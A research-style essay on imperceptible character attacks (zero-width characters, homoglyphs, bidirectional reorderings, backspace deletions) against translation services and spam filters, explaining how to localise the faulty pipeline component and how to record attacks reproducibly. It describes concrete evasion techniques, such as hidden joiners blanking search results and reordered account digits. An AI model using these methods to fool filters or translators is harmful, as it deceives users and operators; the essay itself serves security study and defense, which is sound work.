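# Why attacks on closed translation and spam systems are hard to explain, and how to find the faulty component

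## What an outsider can see of a translation or spam service

Machine translation services and spam filters both pass text through a machine-learning model, a program that gets its behaviour from training examples instead of hand-written rules. Both can fail when someone changes a few characters of the text. These character-level perturbations may be visible, like typing errors, or invisible, like characters that take up no room on the screen. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) reported that a single imperceptible change can significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and that its attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google.

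Making a translation service fail is easier than explaining why it failed. Outsiders can send text and read the translation, but they can't see the model or the software that cleans the text and splits it into pieces beforehand. A defect in any of these could produce the same wrong sentence. For example, an attack from *Fall of Giants* (2021) inserts zero-width characters into a sentence, and it misled several services, including Google Translate. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) says that, from outside, it is "impossible to determine precisely why the attack was successful", because the cause may be a bug in the preprocessing or in the model itself.

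### From bytes to a translation

When a user sends the sentence "The bank opens at nine." to an English-to-French service, their computer transmits a row of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The service turns the bytes back into characters using Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number called its code point. The four letters of "bank" are U+0062, U+0061, U+006E and U+006B. Boucher (2024), in his Cambridge doctoral thesis *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, counts 143,859 characters from 154 scripts in Unicode at the time. An encoding defines how code points become bytes, and UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one to four bytes for each code point. The example sentence has 23 characters, all from the basic Latin set, so it has 23 code points and takes up 23 bytes in UTF-8.

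Some code points are invisible when displayed. The zero-width space, U+200B, is one of 24 such characters that the attack in *Fall of Giants* can use. Changing "bank" to ba⟨U+200B⟩nk leaves the sentence looking the same in any common font, but the sentence now has 24 code points and 26 bytes, since UTF-8 encodes U+200B as three bytes. Adding more of these characters doesn't change how the text looks either. The title of one chapter in Boucher's thesis contains a thousand of them and still reads "Bad Characters". Homoglyphs are visible characters that look alike but have different code points, such as the Latin a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic а (U+0430). A program that compares code points treats those two letters as different characters, just as it does a and z.

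The service first normalises the characters by applying rules that remove, replace or merge some of them. It needs a few such rules even if nobody attacks it. Unicode allows é to be written as a single code point or as a plain e followed by a combining accent, and a system that kept these apart would treat "café" as two different words. The Unicode standard defines normalisation forms that merge such spellings, but they do not remove U+200B or turn a Cyrillic а into a Latin one. The service's engineers choose any further rules, and may delete invisible characters, replace them with spaces or let them through.

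Next, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units in the model's vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Early systems had a vocabulary of whole words and replaced every word outside it with the same unknown token, so the model could not tell one unfamiliar word from another. Most current systems use subword tokenization, which keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones into parts. For example, "banknotes" might become "bank" and "notes".

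Byte pair encoding is a common way to find those parts. It starts from single characters, joins the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in the training text, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Suppose it has learned to join b with a, n with k, and then "ba" with "nk". The word "bank" then becomes one token. In ba⟨U+200B⟩nk, "ba" and "nk" are no longer neighbours, so the last join cannot happen and three pieces remain: "ba", a piece for the invisible character, and "nk". The middle piece is the unknown token if the vocabulary has no entry for U+200B. According to Boucher, an invisible character inside a word produces an unknown token and may also split the word into shorter ones. Some tokenizers keep all 256 byte values in the vocabulary and so never produce the unknown token. They would encode the character as three byte tokens, and the word would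 still be split.

The model takes the sequence of token numbers and computes a sequence of French tokens for a translator, or usually a score for a spam filter. Postprocessing turns this result into what the user gets. It joins the French tokens into a sentence with the right spaces and capitals, or compares the spam score with a threshold to decide where to file the message.

The whole route fits in one line:

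$$y = D(M(T(N(x))))$$

- $x$ is the text that the user sends, as a sequence of code points.
- $N$ is normalisation, which takes text and returns text.
- $T$ is the tokenizer, which takes text and returns token numbers.
- $M$ is the model.
- $D$ is postprocessing.
- $y$ is the output, the only thing on the far side that the user can observe.

$N$ and $T$ together make up the preprocessing. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) similarly describes an image-recognition service as a preprocessor, a neural network and a postprocessor in sequence. For text, it is useful to split the preprocessor in two because an added character can cause a problem at either step.

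Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) had already treated the model as one part among several in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security that built its account of possible attacks around the whole data-processing pipeline. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models sit inside larger pipelines. The one-line formula describes only the simplest case. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a real system may contain several models as well as hand-written rules, and that some inputs never reach a model.

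### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that resembles an ordinary one but makes the system go wrong. Definitions of "wrong" differ. Boucher counts an attack as successful when the perturbation $p$ changes the output of the system $f$, so that $f(p(x)) \neq f(x)$. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, compare the output with the image's true label. The two definitions agree for a classifier whose first answer was right, but they can disagree for a translator, because a sentence has many good translations. If an added character changes "à neuf heures" to "à 9 heures", the output has changed but is still correct. For translation, an adversarial example is therefore best defined as an altered text $x'$, close to $x$ by some stated measure, such that the service translates $x$ correctly and $x'$ incorrectly.

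Closeness has to be defined for text, because text has no natural equivalent of a faint change in colour. One measure is the number of inserted or replaced characters, and Boucher sets a budget for that number. He also notes that a larger budget doesn't make the attack more visible when the added characters are invisible.

The definition refers to the service, not the model. Juuti and colleagues likewise define adversarial examples against the whole programming interface, including preprocessing. An input can therefore be adversarial for a service even if its model made no mistake. An adversarial input also doesn't require an adversary. Apruzzese and colleagues remark that making and using such an example is malicious, but the example itself is not. Anyone who pastes text from a web page into a translator may unknowingly include a zero-width space.

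### Open, closed and invisible systems

How far anyone can trace an error through the four symbols between $x$ and $y$ depends on their access to the system. Apruzzese and colleagues call a machine-learning system open if its source code is public, closed if its users can inspect neither the code nor the components, and invisible if its workings are not apparent to the ordinary people whose actions it processes.

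| | What an outsider can send | What an outsider can see | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open system | Any input, to any component | The output and every intermediate result | Preprocessing code and model weights |
| Closed system | Text to the service as a whole, perhaps for a fee or up to a limit | The final output | None of the components |
| Invisible system | Text that may or may not reach it | Nothing, or a late and indirect sign | None of the components |

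The table defines an open system slightly more strictly than Apruzzese and colleagues do. They require only public source code, which is enough to describe what attackers face. Diagnosis also requires the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because code without weights cannot reproduce a translation. Apruzzese and colleagues' examples of open systems include GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. For closed systems, their examples are Google Translate, which anybody may use freely, and the image-recognition company Clarifai, which restricts use by fees or query limits.

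Closed systems vary in how much they return. Suya and colleagues distinguish interfaces that return only a label, those that add confidence scores for a few of the most likely answers, and those that add scores for all of them. In 2017, labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* described an attack on Google Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service that gave scores for a small number of likely classes. Juuti and colleagues cite measurements on an image classifier in which finding one adversarial example took about 10,000 queries when the interface returned every score, and about 50,000 when it returned only the top one. A translation website typically returns a sentence and no scores, which puts it near the label-only end of this range. But a sentence carries more detail than a label, and stray fragments in it can hint at what happened inside the system, though they can't establish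 it.

Users of an invisible system do not see even a label. Apruzzese and colleagues write that ordinary users may not know whether anything happened, when it happened, why, or what changed as a result. Their example is Facebook's spam defence, which has four layers. The first three test whether an action is automated, whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and whether its activity looks abusive. Only the fourth examines the content, and it contains the models that researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears cannot tell which layer stopped it, and the system may respond differently to the same post at different times.

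A mail filter on the recipient's server puts the sender of a message in a similar position. The category depends on the observer, since the same filter may be closed to the administrator who bought it and open to the company that wrote it. Suya and colleagues have a matching category, "no interactive access", for an attacker who gets one attempt and cannot learn from feedback. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems, whose designers never meant outsiders to query them.

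Many papers classify attacks as white-box or black-box, but they define these terms differently. For Papernot and colleagues, a white-box attacker has some information about the model or its training data. For Juuti and colleagues, a client with white-box access knows every function exactly, and the preprocessor and postprocessor do nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose "gray-box" attacker knew as much as another paper's "white-box" attacker. They recommend dropping these terms and stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each component is perfect, limited or zero. By their definition, someone who knows the model perfectly but knows nothing about the preprocessing has limited knowledge of the system. A researcher could realistically be in this position, and have good reason to think that a commercial service runs a published model but no idea which characters the service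 deletes first.

### Two services with the same wrong answer

An outsider cannot identify the cause of a failure from a service's output. Suppose two services, A and B, both correctly translate "The bank opens at nine." as "La banque ouvre à neuf heures." Both fail when "bank" contains a zero-width space.

| Step | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | The ba⟨U+200B⟩nk opens at nine. | The ba⟨U+200B⟩nk opens at nine. |
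| After normalisation | The ba⟨U+200B⟩nk opens at nine. | The ba nk opens at nine. |
| Tokens for the altered word | "ba", unknown token, "nk" | "ba", "nk" |
| Output | La ba nk ouvre à neuf heures. | La ba nk ouvre à neuf heures. |

In A, normalisation keeps the character, so the model receives a word with an unknown token in the middle. It handles this sequence badly because its training data contained nothing like it. In B, normalisation replaces the character with a space, so the model receives "ba nk", two short words that mean nothing in English. It copies them into the French, which is the usual and reasonable way to treat names and codes. B's model translates its input faithfully, and the error comes from normalisation.

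B is plausible. U+200B marks word boundaries in scripts that don't print spaces between words, such as Khmer, so an engineer could have a good reason to turn it into a space. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a similar case in image recognition, an attack in which preprocessing altered the picture so much that its correct label changed. The model correctly labeled the altered picture, but the system as a whole gave the wrong label for the original.

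An outsider who suspects the invisible character will remove it and try again. Both services then translate correctly, because the text without the character is the original sentence. The vendor can get the same result by adding a rule to $N$ that strips the character. If $x'$ is the altered sentence and $x$ the clean one, the rule makes $N(x') = N(x)$, so $T$, $M$ and $D$ give the same output for both, leaving aside any randomness in the model. Stripping therefore defeats every attack that only inserts invisible characters, provided that the service handles the clean sentence correctly. Because this is true whatever $T$, $M$ and $D$ are, an outsider cannot tell from the fix whether the service is more like A or more like B.

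Defining "fault" makes the difference between the two precise. A fault is a component whose repair alone makes the failure disappear. The failure is the whole class of errors, covering all words with that character inside, and the repair must not spoil translations that were already right. A line in $D$ that changes "ba nk" to "banque" meets neither condition.

Service A has two candidate faults under this definition. The translation fails only when normalisation lets the character through and the model cannot handle the resulting input, so fixing either would correct it. The vendor can strip the character in $N$ and leave the model alone, or leave $N$ alone and retrain $M$ on text containing such characters until it treats "ba", unknown token, "nk" as "bank". (Someone could also make the tokenizer skip the character, but that is the same stripping rule applied one step later.) Both remain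 candidates until someone makes each repair separately and checks the result.

The second repair is not a natural one in B, because once normalisation has put in the space, $N(x')$ is identical to what a user would get by typing "The ba nk opens at nine." with an ordinary space. No later component can tell the two inputs apart. Retraining could teach the model to treat "ba nk" as "bank", but only by changing its answer for everyone who types those two words on purpose, perhaps because they are a name. In A the model receives a sequence that ordinary typing never produces, so it can learn a new answer for that sequence without having to change its answers to ordinary text.

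What counts as a repair under the definition depends on what each component ought to do, and people can disagree about that. Some readers may expect a good translator to ignore stray spaces and recognize that "The ba nk opens at nine." refers to a bank. By that standard, B's model is a second fault. But anyone who blames the model has to say that it should correct spacing errors, which is a different complaint from saying that it cannot handle zero-width characters.

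The vendor needs this distinction to decide which component to fix. Retraining B's model on text full of zero-width characters would not help, since the characters never reach it. Stripping them in A repairs the service but leaves the model unchanged, so the failure may recur if the vendor uses the same model in another product with different normalisation. A rule that strips invisible characters everywhere would also damage correct text, because some of them are needed for spelling. Persian, for example, uses the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, to keep certain letters apart.

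Published explanations mostly describe something like A. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, attributes the effect of invisible characters and homoglyphs mainly to tokenization, where the characters, which are missing from the model's dictionary, become unknown tokens or wrong subwords. *Fall of Giants* attributes the effect of zero-width characters to what it calls the indexing stage, where text becomes numbers. Both explanations are plausible if the characters reach the tokenizer intact. Outsiders don't know whether this happens in a closed service, so applying either explanation to Google Translate assumes that it resembles A. Repair experiments on an open model can test such an explanation, at least for that model.

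### What it takes to reproduce a result

Fully reproducing a failure means running the same computation again and getting the same output. This requires the exact input, down to the code points, because a copy that has lost its zero-width space is a different input. It also requires the same $N$, $T$, $M$ and $D$, meaning the versions of the preprocessing code, vocabulary, weights and postprocessing that produced the first result. The settings, including the language pair, must match, as must any random choices the model makes while generating its output. Finally, checking the result requires a complete record of the original output.

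With an open system, a researcher can save all of this, and a stranger can rerun the failure ten years later. With a closed service, an outsider has only the input (if they saved it properly), the output, the date, and whatever settings the interface exposes. The vendor withholds the four components, may not say which version answered a given request, and can replace any component without notice. Repeating the query is still worth doing, but it may not rerun the same computation.

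An adversarial image that labsix published in December 2017 fooled Google Cloud Vision at the time, but it no longer did when Juuti and colleagues tried it in March 2019. They attributed this to Google having retrained the system in the meantime. That may well be right, though a change in how the service resized images could have looked the same from outside. The 2017 result was correct for the system labsix tested, but outsiders could no longer query that system.

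Code published with an attack on a closed service lets others generate $x'$ again, but it does not include the service that $x'$ once fooled. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. About half of the papers came with source code, and a fifth reported experiments on real machine-learning systems.

The normalised text $N(x')$ would distinguish A from B better than anything else a closed service withholds, because it would still contain U+200B in A but would contain a space in B. It is a single line of text, far smaller than the model and less of a trade secret.

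## Character changes that broke commercial translation

A few years before Boucher and colleagues tried invisible characters, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) measured how visible typing errors affect machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, they put errors into French, German and Czech texts and compared how well four systems translated the clean and faulty versions into English. Three were open models: Nematus, which splits words with byte pair encoding, and char2char and charCNN, which work from single letters. The fourth was Google Translate.

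### How BLEU scores a translation

Both studies measure quality with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \, B \, (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

- $p_1$ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference. $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ are the same share for sequences of two, three and four words.
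- $B$ is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference.

An example from Boucher and colleagues shows the arithmetic. The English sentence is "And I think about my father." and the reference is "Et je pense à mon père." After they put one zero-width joiner (U+200D) inside "about", an open model wrote "Et je pense que c'est un bout de course pour mon père", roughly "And I think it's the end of the road for my father." With the full stop as a word and "c'est" as a single word, the output has 13 words, and 6 of them occur in the reference. So do 4 of its 12 pairs and 2 of its 11 triples, but none of its 10 four-word sequences. A zero there would make the whole score zero, so a common smoothing rule counts it as half a match:

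$$100\left(\frac{6}{13}\cdot\frac{4}{12}\cdot\frac{2}{11}\cdot\frac{0.5}{10}\right)^{1/4} \approx 19.3$$

This agrees with the score they print.

For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the counts from all sentences before dividing. Even a good system scores far below 100, because a sentence has many good translations and the reference is only one of them. For the same reason, a lower score doesn't prove a translation is wrong. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that chrF, a measure based on shared character sequences, agreed with human judges significantly better than BLEU did.

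### What typing errors did

Belinkov and Bisk made some of their errors by rule. One rule swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of at least four letters, leaving the first and last in place. Another replaced one letter in each word with a neighbouring key. They also collected natural errors from Wikipedia's edit histories and from language learners' writing, and substituted a recorded error for every word that had one. In the German test text this affected about 40% of the words. The BLEU scores for German into English were:

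| System | Clean text | Letters swapped | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Google Translate | 38.7 | not reported | not reported | 18.6 |

Hardly anyone types a mistake in every word, so the middle columns show an extreme case. But the open models' scores dropped substantially even when only a small share of the words contained errors. Reading single letters helped somewhat with the artificial errors, but not enough to make the output useful. Given a German paragraph with scrambled letters, Nematus left many of the words unchanged and turned "die Buhcstbaen" into "the Buhcstbaen". A model can thus fail by copying unfamiliar words, which looks much like the copied "ba nk" of the imaginary services A and B.

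Google Translate lost more than half its score on natural errors in French (43.3 to 16.7) and in Czech (26.5 to 12.3). Belinkov and Bisk then ran the faulty texts through Google's spell checker, accepted its first suggestion for each mistake it found, and translated the result. This in effect added a normalisation step in front of a closed service. The German score rose from 18.6 to 25.0, about a third of the way back to 38.7. The French score recovered less than a fifth of its loss, and the Czech score fell slightly, to 11.2. The remaining loss doesn't show how well Google's model copes with errors, because the spell checker missed some mistakes and changed others to the wrong word.

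With open models, they could change the training data instead. They built a model that averages the letters of each word, so letter order doesn't affect its output. Training it on one kind of error greatly improved its score on that kind but barely helped with the other. Trained on clean French text, the model scored 4.3 on keyboard typos and 12.6 on natural errors. A version trained on keyboard typos scored 29.8 on typos and 13.2 on natural errors, while one trained on natural errors scored 5.3 on typos and 27.5 on natural errors.

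Training on typos also made the model worse on clean text. Its score there is the same as its score on scrambled text, because it ignores letter order. That score fell from 34.3 to 31.9 after training on French typos, and from 27.5 to 10.0 after training on German ones. The German version handled typos better (8.8, up from 3.3), but it spoiled translations that had been right, so it does not count as a repair under the definition of a fault.

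### Four changes that leave the text looking the same

A reader can see a typo and correct it. Boucher and colleagues looked for changes that a reader would not see. They count a change as imperceptible if a program that follows the Unicode standard displays the text exactly as before, or if the difference is too subtle for the average reader to notice in a common font. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, and it also forms the second chapter of Boucher's thesis. Their changes fall into four classes:

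| Class | Change to the stored text | Expected effect on the tokens | Normalisation that would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Adds code points that display as nothing | An unknown token; inside a word, perhaps several shorter words as well | Remove the characters |
| Homoglyphs | Replaces a letter with a lookalike | A rare token that the model handles less well, or an unknown token | Map each lookalike to the usual letter |
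| Reorderings | Stores letters in a different order and adds control characters that correct the order on screen | The letters in their stored order, with unknown tokens for the control characters | Store the letters in the order in which they appear on screen |
| Deletions | Adds letters, each followed by a backspace | The added letters, with unknown tokens for the backspaces | Carry out the backspaces |

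The third column lists what Boucher and colleagues expect, based on how tokenizers generally work. Their examples show what a translator does with such inputs. They inserted invisible characters into "The technology is there to do it.", including one between the e and the c of "technology", and the French output contained "la chnologie de l'environnement". The model had evidently received "chnology" as a unit and given it a French ending. In another sentence, they replaced the h of "she" and letters in two other words with lookalikes, and the translation ended in "le scribe e", with a stray e.

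Reorderings exploit Unicode's support for Hebrew and Arabic, which run from right to left. Software chooses the display order of a line that mixes these scripts with English, and control characters let a writer override that choice. A text can therefore store the digits 4321 but display 1234. When Boucher and colleagues translated "Send money to account 1234" with the digits stored this way, the French output contained "compte 4321".

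That translation is hard to attribute to a fault in the model. If preprocessing discards the control character, the model receives the same input as if someone had typed 4321, and it translates the number correctly. Retraining couldn't help, because a model that reversed this number would also reverse account numbers that people had typed normally. This would be a published example of the problem in service B. If the control character reaches the model, as an unknown token or as a token of its own, the model has some sign that the order is unusual. But every unknown character produces the same unknown token, so a model could hardly learn from it to reverse the digits.

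The deletions are less practical than the other classes. Most programs do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker usually has to send the code points to the service directly. In later tests with web pages, Boucher found that deletions left visible traces in most browsers.

### The search for damaging changes

Boucher and colleagues used a search program to place the changes. For each sentence, the program tried a set of random placements, combined and altered them over several rounds, and kept those that changed the translation most. It measured change by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The program needed only the translation, so the same method worked on open and closed systems.

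| | Open model | Google and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| System | English-French model from Fairseq, Facebook's open-source toolkit | Google Translate and the translation service on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform |
| Sentences | 500 from a standard test set, WMT14 | 20 for each service |
| Changes per sentence | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| Rounds of search | At most 10 | At most 3 |

The search on the open model averaged 432 seconds per example. Because the commercial services charged for translations, the team tested them with a smaller sample and a shorter search. The team also kept inputs to these services below 50 characters, and one altered character is a larger share of a short sentence than of a long one. Differences between the open model's curve and a service's curve may therefore come from the sentences or the search as well as from the systems.

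The search influenced which failures appear in the paper because it selected for the largest difference from the original translation, whether or not the new translation was wrong. A translation that repeats a word forty times scores very high because its length alone makes it differ from a short original by many characters. The results show the worst case that a limited search could find for each sentence. Someone who accidentally pastes a zero-width space into a translator will often see less damage, although Boucher notes that random placements also tended to be quite effective.

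"Five changes" also means different things for different classes. One invisible character or one homoglyph counts as one change, but a deletion adds two characters, a letter and its backspace, and a reordering adds ten control characters, so five reorderings add fifty. On the open model, reorderings moved the translation furthest from the reference in Levenshtein distance, but that could be partly because they add more characters.

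### What happened to the translations

On the open model, translation quality fell in all four classes, and it fell further as the number of changes grew. Boucher and colleagues report the same for both commercial services, though they plot the average BLEU scores as curves and give no table of values. They say that, across all their tasks, three changes can functionally break most models.

They do print exact scores for the sentence about the father, which they translated with the Fairseq model after adding zero-width characters:

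| Characters added | BLEU | French output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | The reference translation, word for word |
| 1 | 19.3 | The end of the road for my father |
| 2 | 12.4 | Worry about "ma masse adipeuse", my body fat |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul should not be confused with another's |
| 4 | 1.9 | "Parent" over and over, with "Je pense" in the middle |
| 5 | 0.9 | "Et" dozens of times, then a few fragments |

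The search started over for each row, so the added characters are in different places and the table doesn't show one text getting steadily worse. The table also covers only one sentence, chosen to illustrate the scores, so it gives little evidence about the average. But the model seems to have translated fragments of split words as if they were whole words. In the second row, the added character splits "about" into "a" and "bout", and the French contains "un bout". In the third, another splits "father" into "fat" and "her", and the French refers to body fat.

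Boucher mentions that the Fairseq models use the Moses tokenizer, which separates words from punctuation before byte pair encoding. If Moses treats a zero-width character as punctuation, "fat" and "her" reach that step as separate words, which would fit the output well. In that case, preprocessing caused most of the error in this row.

Splitting the altered words cannot by itself explain the fifth row, where neither "think" nor "father" contained an added character. The model correctly translated "think" as "Je pense", but it translated "father" as "parent" and repeated it again and again. Its reaction to unfamiliar tokens elsewhere in the sentence probably contributed, so this failure may involve a second fault, in the model itself.

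BLEU does not capture these differences. A fluent sentence about souls and a stream of repeated nouns both score 1.9. The score can also be far too high. If the reference for the account example is the same French sentence with the right number, the output with 4321 matches 5 of 6 words, 4 of 5 pairs, 3 of 4 triples and 2 of 3 four-word sequences. It scores 76, even though it would send money to the wrong account. Judging how harmful or how similar two failures are requires reading the translations.

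Character changes can also slow the translator without making its output wrong. Boucher and colleagues tested this on the Fairseq model, again with 500 sentences, by having the search maximise running time instead of the difference in output. They report that these inputs slowed the model at least twofold and that reorderings were among the most effective. Each reordering adds ten control characters to the input, and the extra length probably explains some of the slowdown.

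There is less evidence about the commercial services. Twenty short sentences show that the services could fail and that the failures weren't limited to one word, since a single Cyrillic letter in "paypal" also changed Google's Russian output. But twenty sentences are too few to reliably estimate how often ordinary sentences fail or to rank the two companies. An eight-word sentence contains only five four-word sequences, so a few lost matches can change the average substantially.

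### Examples that worked on both services

Boucher and colleagues also sent each service the examples they had made for the other. These examples "appeared to be meaningfully effective" there too, and the team concluded that imperceptible adversarial examples can transfer between models. This result does not prove that Google and Microsoft had the same fault.

The test supports a narrower conclusion. Normalisation that fully undoes a change also prevents the failure, so whenever an example damaged both translations, neither company's normalisation had fully undone the change. This holds whatever the models are like, but it shows only what the two hidden normalisation steps failed to do.

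The two services could both have passed the characters unchanged to models that had never been trained on them, or both could have replaced the characters with spaces. They could also have had different faults. Services A and B go wrong at different steps, yet an example made on A would still transfer to B, so two systems can fail on the same input without having the same fault.

The result is harder to interpret without a comparison to random placements. If random placements already do considerable damage, examples made for Google will damage Microsoft's translations even if the search found nothing that applies to both. A researcher could test this by giving each service three sets of inputs with the same class and number of changes: random placements, examples made for the other service, and examples made for the service itself. If examples made for the other service do no more harm than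 random placements, transfer shows only that both services are weak against that class of change.

If the borrowed examples do more harm, the exact position of the changes must matter to both services. That would suggest that the services use similar tokenizers or similar models, because a normalisation rule usually treats a character the same way wherever it occurs. The result would not be conclusive, because two tokenizers built from similar English text will split many words alike, and two models trained on similar text may depend on the same words for the meaning of a sentence.

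The choice of characters also matters. The search used three zero-width characters, U+200B, U+200C and U+200D, and the curves combine their results, but a company may treat them differently. When Boucher later tested Google's search engine, a separate product, it handled U+200C and U+200D well but not U+200B. If a translation service had a similar rule, a single curve for all "invisible characters" would average one character the service handles badly with two it handles well, and examples with U+200D might fail to transfer while examples with U+200B succeeded.

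### Measured effects and inferred causes

Boucher and colleagues measured inputs and outputs. They found that the altered sentences produced worse translations on Fairseq, Google Translate and Microsoft's service, that more changes did more damage, and that examples carried over between the commercial services. They published their code and all their adversarial examples, so others can check the Fairseq results on the same model.

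Their explanation of the cause is an inference, and they word it as one. They write that the cause "is model-specific" and that they "expect" typical models to treat a token differently when unknown tokens surround it. They ran every experiment, including those on open models, without using the model's weights or internal state. This made the open and closed tests comparable and matched a real attacker's position, but it also meant they did not trace an altered sentence through the Fairseq model or separate the effect of the unknown token from that of the split word.

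Contrary to the team's expectation, invisible characters had no effect on several of the text classifiers in the study. The team suggested that the models had learned to handle such characters from their training data or, more likely for one of these models, that the tokenizer ignored them during preprocessing. They did not test either explanation.

*Fact-Saboteurs* reports that the search for attacks on automated fact-checking often altered the words that mattered most to a claim, such as names and main verbs. Such an attack might succeed because the system loses an important word, in which case it would hardly matter whether an unknown token or a wrong fragment replaced it. The translation failures seem to involve both lost words and wider damage. The "body fat" in the father sentence is a wrong fragment, while the repetition suggests that the errors had spread beyond the altered words.

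The explanation is even weaker for Google and Microsoft. A reader can look up which tokenizer the Fairseq model uses, but for the two commercial services, the third column of the table of classes assumes that they resemble service A.

### Translation services since 2021

Findings about commercial services tend to stay in use after the systems tested have changed. *Invisible Threats* (2023), a study of text-recognition software that an attacker has altered to emit invisible characters, relies on the earlier zero-width attack as evidence that tools from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft can fail on such text. If they still fail, a scanner running the altered software could break a translation without the author or the reader doing anything unusual. But the evidence only covers the services at the time they were tested, and Boucher and colleagues disclosed their attacks to the companies, which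 gave them a reason to change their systems.

The measurements from 2017 to 2021 therefore don't show whether Google Translate or Microsoft's service still fails on these inputs in 2026, or which models the services run now. A newer model may well cope better with some changes to the input, though not necessarily these. Google Research's *Robust Neural Machine Translation* describes a model that lost less quality than its rivals when researchers replaced random words in the input with similar ones. But replacing one ordinary word with another doesn't necessarily produce an unknown token or split a word, so the result doesn't predict what the model would do with a typo or a zero-width space. A published research model also doesn't show what the commercial service uses.

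Peters and Martins (2024) ask whether translation models in general have become more robust in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*. The models may have become more robust to typing errors but not to invisible characters. Large models learn from huge amounts of ordinary text, which contains many misspellings such as "bnak", and the French results from 2017 suggest that training on an error helps a model handle it. Zero-width characters inside English words, as in ba⟨U+200B⟩nk, are much rarer in such text, and whoever prepares the training data may remove them, in which case the model would get no practice with them.

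Tokenizers have also changed. Those that fall back on bytes don't produce unknown tokens, so that part of the 2021 explanation doesn't apply to them, but words are still split. If preprocessing drops the control characters without applying them, a reordered account number would still come out in the wrong order, however capable the model is.

In translation services built on large language models, character errors can also occur in the instruction to translate, which is part of the prompt along with the user's text. *How Important is \`Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) examines how much the quality of the prompt's English matters. The vendor normally writes the instruction and the user supplies only the text, so robustness to a misspelt instruction is the vendor's concern and is weak evidence of how the service handles a badly encoded sentence.

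Repeating the 2021 tests today may produce correct translations, but that would not show whether the vendor had added a normalisation rule or replaced the model.

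## Recording an attack so that it can be repeated

When Boucher and colleagues first wrote up their attacks, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results. The same phrase with 250 zero-width joiners (U+200D) inserted looked identical on screen but returned none. The researchers note that they got this result before reporting the problem to Google.

If someone tries the query today and finds the usual millions of pages, Google may have started to remove the joiners, or the person's clipboard may have dropped them before the query reached Google. The person can't tell which happened from the new result alone. The original description doesn't help much either, because it gives only the phrase, the character and the number of copies.

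### What to save

A good record lets a stranger send the same input in the same way and compare the new output with the old one.

| Record | What it should contain | Why a repeat needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact bytes in a file, and a list of the code points | A copy that has lost an invisible character is a different input |
| Request | The data that the browser or script actually sent | The text may have changed on the way |
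| Interface | Web page, app or API (an interface for programs); for an API, also the endpoint (the address that receives requests) and the model name | The vendor may run different software behind each one |
| Settings | Language pair, and whether automatic language detection was on | A Cyrillic letter in an English sentence could change the detected language |
| Time and place | Date, time, time zone, country and type of account | Vendors can introduce a change gradually, to some users first |
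| Response | The complete raw reply, including errors and empty replies | A screenshot doesn't show invisible characters in the output |
| Unchanged sentence | Several runs, mixed in with the altered ones | The output may vary even when the input doesn't |
| Search | How many altered versions the researcher tried, and how they chose the one they report | The best of a hundred tries will look stronger than a single try |
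| Judgement | The rule for calling a translation wrong, and who applied it | A stricter judge would find more failures in the same outputs |

A vendor can replace a model and keep its name, so the name alone doesn't identify the version that was attacked. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) tested how Google, Bing and the open-source program Elasticsearch handle altered text. They report the Elasticsearch version, 8.5.3, which a reader can install and run. For Google and Bing, the record has to give the date of the test instead.

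A missing date can make an old result look new. The 2021 paper states that "at the time of writing" Google Translate turned "paypal" with a Cyrillic а into the Russian word for father. Boucher's thesis, published in 2024, repeats that sentence verbatim. A later chapter reports that Google Translate now seems to handle such lookalikes. Both statements can be true if the first dates from 2021, but a reader who sees only the first would think the failure persisted.

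Runs of the unchanged input matter because a service may handle that input badly too. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues copied 100 encyclopedia articles to a website in eight versions, one unaltered and seven with different character changes. They then used Google to search the whole site for each title, altered in the same way as the page they wanted to find. With zero-width joiners in the title, the matching page appeared among the first results only 34% of the time, but unaltered titles did little better, at 39%. The team suspects that Google treated the unaltered pages and the pages with joiners as duplicates and picked one at random.

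Earlier requests can also affect the output, so the team started a new session for every question when they tested chatbots. Anyone testing a translator built on a chatbot should do the same and record that they did.

### Changes before the text reaches the service

In the formula for a translation service, the text $x$ went straight to normalisation. In practice, other software usually handles it first. If $C$ stands for whatever the clipboard, PDF viewer, browser or app does to the text, the formula becomes:

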